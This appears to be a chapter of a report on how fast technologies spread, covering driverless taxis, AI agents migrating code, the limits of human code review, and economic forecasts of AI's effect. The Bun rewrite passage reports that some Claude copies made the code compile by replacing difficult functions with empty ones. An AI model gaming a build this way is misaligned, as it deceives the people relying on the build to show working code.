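Driverless taxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, on roads that governments had already built. A passenger needs only a phone to order one, whereas each hospital had to connect radiology AI tools to its own systems, even though its images were already digital. The largest operators are Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese internet company Baidu, which runs a service called Apollo Go. Driverless taxis still arrived years later than their developers forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of slow diffusion.

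### From Google's project to paid rides

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. The engineers chose ten routes in California, each 100 miles long, and by the end of 2010 their cars had completed all ten without a person taking over. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected self-driving cars to provide most of his company's rides within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

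All of these forecasts were wrong. Google turned its project into a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. A year later Waymo was testing cars near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. It began a paid service there in December 2018, usually with an employee at the wheel, and opened fully driverless rides to the public in October 2020.

Neither missing infrastructure nor the law explains most of this delay. Roads, satellite navigation and mobile networks already existed. Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011, and Arizona's governor invited companies to test them in 2015, but no company offered the public driverless rides in either state until 2020. Even in stricter California, permission to test with a driver was easy to get. According to a legislative analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test cars with a driver, down from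 a peak of 58, but only six have a permit to test without a driver.

The cars were not reliable enough. In 2016 Waymo reported that drivers had taken over from the software 124 times in about 636,000 miles of testing in California. In 2020 it reported 21 takeovers in about 629,000 miles. Companies decide which takeovers to report, so this roughly sixfold improvement in four years is a rough estimate.

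### Why rare events took so long

*TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a driving simulator, reports that an average human driver has about 1.86 crashes per million miles, or one every 540,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still complete a 1,000-mile demonstration without a crash about 98 per cent of the time. Completing Google's ten routes in 2010 therefore could not show whether a car was as safe as a human driver or far more dangerous.

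Many crashes begin with something unusual, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A car may meet any one of these situations only once in hundreds of thousands of miles, but there are so many kinds that it regularly meets one or another. After engineers teach the software to handle the most common ones, many others remain, and they have to find these by driving or simulating very long distances.

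Deaths are rarer still, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths in 250 million miles, and would have about a 5 per cent chance of having none. A company would therefore have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that its cars were less deadly than human drivers.

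### How the cars compare with human drivers

Researchers compare driverless cars' crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with a human benchmark for the same kinds of road in the same areas. They have to choose which crashes to count, because people often don't report minor ones. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. The human figure is 1.86, but Waymo's includes any contact, however minor. Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag give a fairer comparison.

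*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main studies. Kusano and colleagues first compared 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving and found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. Their later paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99), and those that set off an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98).

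Insurance claims provide a separate check because they do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when compared only with new cars with modern driver-assistance systems, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

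Waymo (2026) has since extended the comparison to more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026, and reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Its safety page reports a difference of 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 82 to 99 per cent, even if the human benchmark is exactly right.

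Waymo employees did much of this research, although the crash reports and insurance claims behind it are harder for a company to influence. Three warm areas, around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, account for 90 per cent of the miles, so the results provide little evidence about driving in snow. The cars also used only urban roads that Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

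### Cars, cities and rides in 2026

Waymo's service grew quickly once the cars worked. It provided 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. FutureSearch gives more than 400,000 for February 2026 and 500,000 for late March. In November the company still reported only that it provided more than half a million. California's official data suggest that growth slowed but did not stop. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, a record and 50 per cent more than a year earlier.

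Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counts 15 American cities where Waymo operates and 15 more that it plans to enter. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in September: more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin. The estimates for all areas total at least 3,600 cars.

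In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. By October 2026 its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities inside and outside China, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Waymo drove 54 million kilometres in California alone in the same quarter.

### What set the pace once the cars worked

Before Waymo opens in a city, its staff drive cars with laser sensors through the streets to record the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. A driverless car compares what its sensors detect with this map to work out exactly where it is. Waymo then tests the cars with employees on board before it offers rides to the public.

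The company also needs depots to charge, clean and repair the cars. The California figures imply that each car there drives up to about 170 miles a day. That is most of the range of the electric Jaguar that makes up much of the fleet, so nearly every car needs charging daily. Waymo has to find sites with enough electrical power close to its passengers, because the cars earn no fares while driving to and from a depot.

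Vehicle supply probably mattered most between 2025 and early 2026. Waymo's fleet grew about 2.4-fold between May 2025, when it had about 1,500 cars, and September 2026, while its rides roughly doubled. Waymo buys finished cars and fits sensors and computers to them at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. Jaguar has stopped making the model Waymo used, so Waymo turned to the Ojai, a van from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr. But by the summer of 2026, cars no longer seemed scarce in California. Waymo's mileage there rose by 18 per cent in the third quarter but its rides fell by 3 per cent, and 48 per cent of the miles were driven without a passenger. Some of those empty miles may have been preparation for new areas.

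Permit requirements vary by state. Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, and for years neither Texas nor Arizona required anything like California's reviews. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, a company must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

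The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's four applications. The last column leaves out the DMV's review.

| Area | Waymo applied | Commission approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 2022 | August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 | 42 |
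| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 | 54 |
| Further parts of northern and southern California, and the Ojai van | January 2026 | August 2026 | 198 |

Waiting for the fourth approval did delay service in San Diego, where Waymo started on 1 September, 18 days after the approval. The regional transit agency had protested that local governments had no say, but the Commission's staff ruled that this was a matter for general policy. It is less clear whether the approval process delayed the Ojai. Waymo opened it to all riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles within five days of the approval, but it did the same in Phoenix, where it did not need California's permission (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

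California's stricter permit rules have not kept Waymo out. The state has more than half of Waymo's cars and about 70 per cent of its rides. It also has large, rich cities close to Waymo's headquarters, which may make the extra paperwork worthwhile.

### A supplier that brings its own infrastructure

Waymo makes the maps, equips the cars and arranges the depots itself, so it does not have to wait for thousands of other organisations. It went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 13 in September. In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's last approval covered parts of 18 counties at once, whereas each English hospital trust had to approve and connect the same chest software.

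Central control also lets a company raise money for the whole system, whereas a small pathology practice has nobody willing to cover seven years of losses on a scanner. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. It needs the money because the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Some of the fleet's remaining problems come from its dependence on public roads. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. In November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway. Waymo could fix the construction zone problem with better software, or highway agencies could publish live digital data on every closure, using an existing common American format. The second remedy would again require many organisations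 to act.

### How one incident can stop a fleet

Central control also carries a risk, because a fault or a breakdown in relations with a regulator can affect every car a company runs. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

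On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging, which Cruise denied. The company had won permission to charge for rides throughout the city only 75 days earlier. Within days it stopped driverless service across the country. It then recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

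The collision stopped Cruise but not Waymo, which won approval for Los Angeles five months later and kept growing. Regulators in China reacted more broadly after about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, probably because of a system fault. Nobody was hurt, but China stopped authorising robotaxis until July, as San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service for four months and brought it back only in some suburbs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

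Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that capability can become the binding constraint again when a service expands. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into work zones, and resumed them in late July. After two more incidents, the DMV banned its driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The first pause seems to have reduced ridership, since rides in California averaged 288,000 a week in July and August, 13 per cent below the April peak.

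### What driverless taxis change about the infrastructure argument

Missing infrastructure is most likely to determine how fast a technology spreads when users have to install it themselves. Hospitals, laboratories and factory owners each had to find the money, choose the equipment and reorganise their own work. Detroit Edison could lend manufacturers motors, but it could not rearrange their buildings. A taxi company can replace the whole service, and passengers can try it for one ride without changing anything else.

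Few services in regulated sectors are as easy to separate from the organisations around them as driverless taxis. For example, a company that scanned slides and ran the AI for small pathology practices would still need the practices to send the slides, their record systems to receive the results and insurers to pay.

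## What set the pace in each case, and whether AI can build what is missing

Driverless taxis and scanned pathology slides were both late, but for opposite reasons. The roads were ready long before the cars were. Scanners have been good enough for diagnosis since about 2015, but most American pathology practices still do not scan their slides. The table compares all seven cases. Its dates are rough, and a technology is "routine" if most of the organisations that could use it do so for at least some of their work, which is a low bar.

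| Case | Technology worked | Infrastructure common | Use routine | Likeliest early constraint | Likeliest later constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | Mid-1880s | About 1917 | 1920s | Cheap electricity | Factories built for steam |
| Business computers | By the 1970s | Late 1990s | Late 1990s | Too few computers | Organisation of work |
| Electronic medical records | By the late 1990s | 2012–18 | By 2018 inside hospitals, still partial between them | Money to buy systems | Data exchange, and incentives not to share |
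| AI in the record system | 2018–23, depending on the tool | By 2018 | Most hospitals by 2024–25 | Ready-made links from the record vendor | Accuracy, and time to check the output |
| Digital pathology and its AI | 2015–17 for scanners, about 2022 for AI | Not yet | Not yet | Scanners and storage, which insurers barely pay for | Payment for AI, and how little it saves |
| AI in radiology | About 2016 | About 2010 | About 2024, for narrow tasks | Capability | Cost, local approval, connections, narrow tools |
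| Driverless taxis | 2020 | Before 2009 | Only in some cities, since about 2023 | Reliability | Cars, depots and permits, then reliability on freeways |

Missing equipment held back motors, computers and digital pathology early on. Hospitals that could not afford a record system had much the same problem, though the remedy there was a payment. In radiology and driverless taxis, the infrastructure was in place and the software had to catch up. Seven cases cannot show whether infrastructure or software lags more often, and starting the list with two famous delays will make delay look normal.

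### Where the arithmetic works

Multiplying readiness by uptake among ready sites gives usable figures for four of the AI tools.

| Tool | Readiness | Uptake among ready sites | Share of all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for primary diagnosis, American pathology practices, 2025 | 15% | 40% | 6% |
| Predictive AI tied to the record system, American hospitals, 2024 | About 98% | About 72% | 71% |
| Generative AI in the record system, American hospitals, 2025 | About 98% | About 62% | 61% |
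| Any AI, British radiology departments, 2025 | Nearly 100% | About 75% | 75% |

The 40 per cent in the top row comes from Clifford's ten large laboratories and is probably too high. The other rows are more reliable. In all three, equipping the last few sites would add almost nothing, so something other than basic equipment must be limiting use.

The number of sites also doesn't show how little some of them use the tool. Even if every doctor at the American hospitals that draft visit notes with AI had the software and used it as often as the doctors in the largest trial, it would cover only about 22 per cent of visits (0.73 × 0.30).

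The other cases don't fit the formula. National figures for electric motors count horsepower instead of factories, so they don't show how many factories could get cheap current. The computer studies measured output, and only at firms that already had computers. An electronic record is itself the infrastructure. A taxi company decides when a city is ready and then opens there, so readiness and uptake are a single decision.

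### How the constraint moves

In every row of the first table, the most likely constraint changed after people had dealt with the earlier one. The same remedy can therefore help one site and be useless to another in the same year. A subsidy for scanners would probably help a small American pathology practice a lot but do nothing for the department in Utrecht. A constraint can also return, as reliability did when Waymo's cars moved onto freeways.

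Money removes some constraints much faster than others. Federal payments helped put basic electronic records in almost every hospital within ten years, but data exchange is still incomplete. A hospital can buy software by itself, but exchange also depends on its rivals' willingness to share. It also has to reorganise its own work before the software saves anything. Paying a hospital for each of its records that another hospital used might have done more for exchange, but Congress did not try that.

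Tools that fit existing work have spread fastest but saved little time. Software that drafts visit notes reached most American hospitals without a subsidy, yet it saves doctors only a small part of their time. The approach tested in the Swedish breast screening trial saved far more because it changed who reads which mammograms. Group drive and unit drive differed in a similar way, because the bigger gains came when owners rearranged the factory.

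The best evidence that institutional conditions matter comes from sites that have the necessary infrastructure but still adopt AI slowly. English hospital trusts had digital chest images and central funding, yet many started using the AI software more than a year late, mostly because of contracts, local approval and the need to connect it to differing systems. Some sites are slow simply because the tool is not worth much to them. But better accuracy alone does not seem to make hospitals with the infrastructure switch quickly, since many kept Epic's first sepsis model long after a better one came out.

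### Does AI arrive with its infrastructure in place?

Factories had to wait for power stations, and offices for cheap computers. The US National Academies' report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because businesses have already made many of the complementary investments, including in data, computing power and the cloud. For many users, generative AI is just a new app or a new feature in an existing one. The report also says that reaching AI's full potential will take time and require new skills, processes and business models.

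The hospital figures support this argument for text, because doctors already had phones with microphones and a record system to put the notes in. The argument fails for pathology, where the data do not exist until someone scans the glass slides.

Banks fall between these cases. They have computerised records of nearly everything they do, but often keep them in systems that are hard to access. According to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026), they spend up to 85 per cent of their IT budgets keeping decades-old systems running. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) describes a back-office employee who reads a balance off an old terminal and types it into a newer web form. The bank has the data and the computers but lacks a link between the two programs.

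Productivity growth by industry is a rough check on what set the pace. The National Academies report that finance and insurance, information, and wholesale trade had some of the strongest American productivity growth from 2005 to 2019, and that these industries are among the most digitised. Productivity grew more slowly than average in health care, transportation, construction and government services. Regulation alone cannot explain this difference, because finance is also heavily regulated. Digital infrastructure fits the pattern better, although some of the difference may arise because output in health care and government is hard to measure.

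### Software agents that rewrite old programs

If the missing piece is software, AI might build it. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by writing, running and correcting code, have become good at software migration, which means moving a program to a new language or computer without changing what it does.

Companies used to avoid such projects because of the cost. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* gives the example of Sentry, a software company that converted 95,000 lines of code by hand in 2021. Two projects from 2026 show how much has changed.

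| Project | Size | Time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, by hand | 95,000 lines | 18 months | $2–4 million in salaries, estimated |
| Bun, with AI agents | 535,496 lines | 11 days | About $165,000 in AI use |
| GitHub's Copilot agent software, with AI agents | Over 800,000 new lines | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of one engineer's time |

Sentry paid roughly $21 to $42 per line and Bun about 31 cents. Bun's figure excludes pay for the people who supervised the agents, but even a generous allowance for that would leave a very large gap.

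Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, led its conversion from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the process. Sumner spent about three hours working out with the AI model Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had Claude write the answers up as a guide. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One copy converted a file, two others looked for mistakes with instructions to assume there were some, and another made the corrections. The converted code did not compile at first, and at one point the agents had about 16,000 errors to clear. After that they fixed failures until the program passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks.

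Early on, copies of Claude undid each other's work, and some got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner usually responded by changing the instructions rather than repairing the code himself. After the switch, users and developers found 19 new faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he had reasons to present the project well. But the program is public, and Anthropic's own coding product has run on the new version since June.

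GitHub moved more gradually, replacing one component at a time while continuing to release new versions to customers. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says the rewrite was not affordable before agents and estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. His teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, though headlines credited Toub alone.

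Both projects suited agents unusually well. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that an agent can check its work against the old program, which serves as the specification, but that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Bun's tests exposed most of that behaviour. A hospital or bank with few tests would have to write them first, and someone would have to decide which oddities matter. If a 1980s loan program rounds interest in an unusual way, for example, that could be a mistake or what the contracts promise.

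*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of one engineer converting a million lines of code in a month. It calls the idea that a few engineers with AI could modernise systems of several million lines in months "dangerously naive", and mentions board members in government and finance who would love to believe it. Sumner's rate works out at about 1.5 million lines a month, so the advertised speed is possible for a single, well-tested program. That doesn't show whether a team could sustain it across a bank's many connected systems.

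### Old systems in banks

Itaú Unibanco, one of Latin America's largest banks, has been moving its systems to the cloud since 2018. These include batch jobs, which are mainframe programs that process large numbers of records in one run. The bank and its contractor GFT say AI agents have cut the time needed to move these jobs by up to 70 per cent (IT Finanzmagazin, *GFT und Itaú Unibanco*, 2026), but they have not said how long the work took before or how many jobs they have moved.

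The Dubai bank Mashreq reports the same figure for a different task, connecting new payment networks, app features and partners to the systems it already runs. Bank staff still do most of this work by hand. PYMNTS's *Mashreq's AI Agents Cut Integration Time Up to 70%* (2026) describes an early pilot there with IBM's agents. The 70% is the best result, not the average, and both figures come from companies with something to sell or a decision to defend. They are plausible given the Bun and GitHub cases, but they are weaker evidence than either.

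PYMNTS's *Banks Add AI Agents, Keep Their 40-Year-Old Cores* (2026) reports that other banks are keeping their core systems, which hold accounts and balances, because replacing them is costly and disruptive, and that two suppliers plan to run agents on top of them. This resembles electric line shaft drive, in which factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Adding agents this way is quick, but the bank keeps paying to maintain the old system.

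Some banks cannot rewrite their core system because they buy it from a supplier. Vigna (2026) argues in *It will take more than an AI wand* that the structure of the market for core systems makes it hard for challengers to win business from the three biggest suppliers. Cheaper code helps a new supplier build a rival product, but it does not persuade a bank to switch.

### What agents can speed up and what they can't

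Many delays in the medical cases involved work that software agents can do or at least help with. Agents could write the connections that English trusts needed for their chest software, propose standard equivalents for each laboratory's own codes, and draft privacy assessments like Antwerp's. Staff would then check the results.

Using AI agents to connect software would shorten a typical project only modestly. Large American pathology laboratories took about ten months to choose and buy a digital system and about a year to install it, connect it and train staff. If half of that year went on connecting software and agents cut that time by 70 per cent, the whole project would shrink from 22 months to about 18. Even if the connections took no time, the project would still take 16 months.

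The remaining months go on things that agents cannot yet do much about:

- Scanners have to come from a factory, and laboratories have to find space for them.
- Trials with patients take as long as the disease does. The Swedish screening trial could not count the cancers that appeared between screenings until the women's next screening was due.
- Patients have to agree to take part in trials, and hospitals have to agree on who may use whose records.
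- Legislation takes time to have an effect. TEFCA began operating about seven years after Congress called for it.

Companies can shorten some waits by spending more. California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test without one, and 50 cars driving 170 miles a day would cover that in about six days. Other waits depend on when someone else acts, such as when the state utilities commission rules on Waymo's applications.

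### Human review as the next limit

When agents produce more work, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. The best evidence on this comes from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually check before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

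The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer barely moved when the order went out, but they rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. Comparing developers with their own earlier output, and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, puts the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. Other methods in the paper gave smaller estimates. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone. Pull requests also got bigger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

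Human review did not keep up. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved about twice as many without comment. The share that AI reviewers checked rose from 19 to 84 per cent. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11).

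Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. These crude measures could miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands any more. Earlier studies of reviewing found similar results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers, whose merged pull requests rose by 98 per cent and review time by 91 per cent, while their organisations delivered software at the same speed.

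For banks and hospitals, the figures for older code may matter more. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code that the company had created since 2022. In older ones, the rise was 12 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, which is young for a bank. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and He and colleagues think its gains are closer to an upper limit than to an average. There is reason to expect more from old code when good tests exist, since the agents on the Bun project converted five years of code in less than two weeks.

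Sumner avoided the limit by checking samples by hand, watching how the AI reviewers behaved and trusting the tests, instead of relying on people to read everything. Hospitals have less freedom to do this. English radiologists have to finish their own assessment before they look at the chest software's findings, and an American doctor remains responsible for a note that software drafted. Because rules require human review in these settings, a faster model does not shorten it unless the rules change.

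The same applies to the paperwork around a new tool. If agents let a trust write its safety documents in an afternoon instead of weeks, more documents will reach an approval committee that meets no more often than before. The trust could let software do some of the checking, as the software company did, but a hospital often cannot undo a missed diagnosis, whereas the company can reverse a bad change the same day.

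## What infrastructure delays mean for estimates of AI's economic effect

Anyone who forecasts AI's effect on national output has to assume how quickly organisations will use it, and forecasts differ widely. According to the Canadian bank BMO, most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026.

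### How economists build a forecast

Most of these forecasts start from a result by the economist Charles Hulten. If one part of the economy cuts its costs by a small percentage, total factor productivity rises by roughly that percentage times the part's share of the economy. For AI, this gives

**gain = share of tasks AI affects × share of those that adopt it × cost saved on each × labour's share of the cost.**

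The best-known estimate of AI's economic effect comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He took every input figure from earlier research and projected ten years ahead.

| Step | Figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks in the economy that AI could affect | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those where using it would pay within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
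| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 57% | 0.7% |

Total factor productivity would therefore be about 0.7 per cent higher after ten years, an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the 27 per cent saving came from experiments on writing and customer service, and he expected AI to save less on tasks that depend more on context.

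Other economists have changed the inputs and obtained much larger estimates. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, mention a recalculation by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that gives 0.7 percentage points a year, as much in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) starts from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by 8 per cent. Continuing that trend for ten years gives an average productivity gain of 175 per cent per task, and the multiplication becomes 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 per cent.

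That figure is too high even if the trend continues. It treats a 175 per cent rise in a worker's productivity as a 175 per cent saving in time, when the actual saving is 64 per cent. Using 64 per cent reduces the total to about 7 per cent. The calculation also drops Acemoglu's second step, and so assumes that AI reaches every task it could affect within ten years. Restoring that step, which counts only 23 per cent of those tasks, would bring the total down to 1.7 per cent. Assumptions about adoption can therefore matter as much as assumptions about the models.

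The forum essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects instead that Acemoglu left out AI's effect on research. Even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth, according to the essay. If so, his estimate misses the largest effect, because it counts only savings on work that people already do.

### How the speed of adoption changes the total

If AI were used in all the tasks that Acemoglu considered, the gain would be 0.199 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 3.1 per cent. The next table assumes that adoption rises linearly until it is complete. The last column gives the total output the country loses compared with immediate full adoption.

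| Years to full adoption | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 40 years | Output lost on the way, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 15% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 61% |

The ten-year forecasts differ fourfold, although the technology is the same in every row and the country ends up equally rich. This kind of delay postpones the gain without changing its eventual size. A low ten-year forecast is therefore weak evidence that AI will never matter much, since it may reflect either a small gain or the early part of a large one.

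People still go without the extra output during the delay, and the delay could also reduce the final gain. AI companies pay for better models partly out of sales, so slower adoption might slow their progress. Some firms that would have gained from AI may close before they adopt it.

Health care makes up about 18 per cent of American GDP. If AI eventually cut the cost of care by a tenth, output would be about 1.8 per cent higher (0.18 × 0.10). If that gain took ten years, it would add 0.18 percentage points a year to growth, more than twice Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy. If it took thirty years, it would add only 0.06 points a year, too little to detect in national statistics.

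Savings in hospitals are far below a tenth. Clinicians with software that drafts visit notes saved 16 minutes for every eight hours of appointments, or 3.3 per cent. If all health workers saved as much and used the time to treat more patients, output would rise by about 0.34 per cent (0.18 × 0.57 × 0.033), or about two months of normal productivity growth. Most health workers do not write visit notes, so the true figure is much lower.

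### Weak links

Multiplying shares works for small changes. It breaks down when one sector improves enormously and the others do not, because people cannot replace one thing with another without limit. A patient with a broken hip has little use for more software. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. For two sectors with outputs *X*₁ and *X*₂ and weights *a*₁ and *a*₂, total output is

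*Y* = (*a*₁*X*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *a*₂*X*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity σ measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. If σ is 1, each sector's share of spending stays the same when prices change. If σ is below 1, the sector that improves more slowly takes a growing share.

If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula simplifies to *Y* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*X*₁ + 0.5/*X*₂). Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in a digital sector and half in care, and each produces one unit. AI then makes the digital workers ten times as productive.

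| | Digital output | Care output | Total output | Care's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Ten times as productive, nobody changes jobs | 500 | 50 | 91 | 91% |
| Ten times as productive, workers move to care | 240 | 76 | 115 | 76% |
| Unlimited digital output, everyone moves to care | No limit | 100 | 200 | 100% |

A tenfold improvement in the digital sector raises total output 2.3-fold once workers have moved between sectors, compared with 3.2-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the sectors' outputs, were 1. Another tenfold improvement would add only 43 per cent more, and no improvement in that sector could raise total output above four times its starting level. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so the same formula implies that unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer if nothing else changed.

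The last column of the table corresponds to Baumol's cost disease. Hospitals have to match the wages that more productive industries pay, even if each nurse treats no more patients, so care becomes more expensive relative to everything else. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that health and social care jobs have grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023, and that their share of employment is approaching 14 to 15 per cent. As workers move into a sector with slow productivity growth, national productivity growth slows too, even if growth within each sector stays the same.

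### Slow and fast models of growth

Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to tasks instead of sectors. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a worker. Switching brings no gain at first because the costs are equal, but gains follow because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American industries they studied. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They got their record of which tasks firms automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic".

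They then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research, which produces better machines. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last tasks that people do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that large gains will not come until machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

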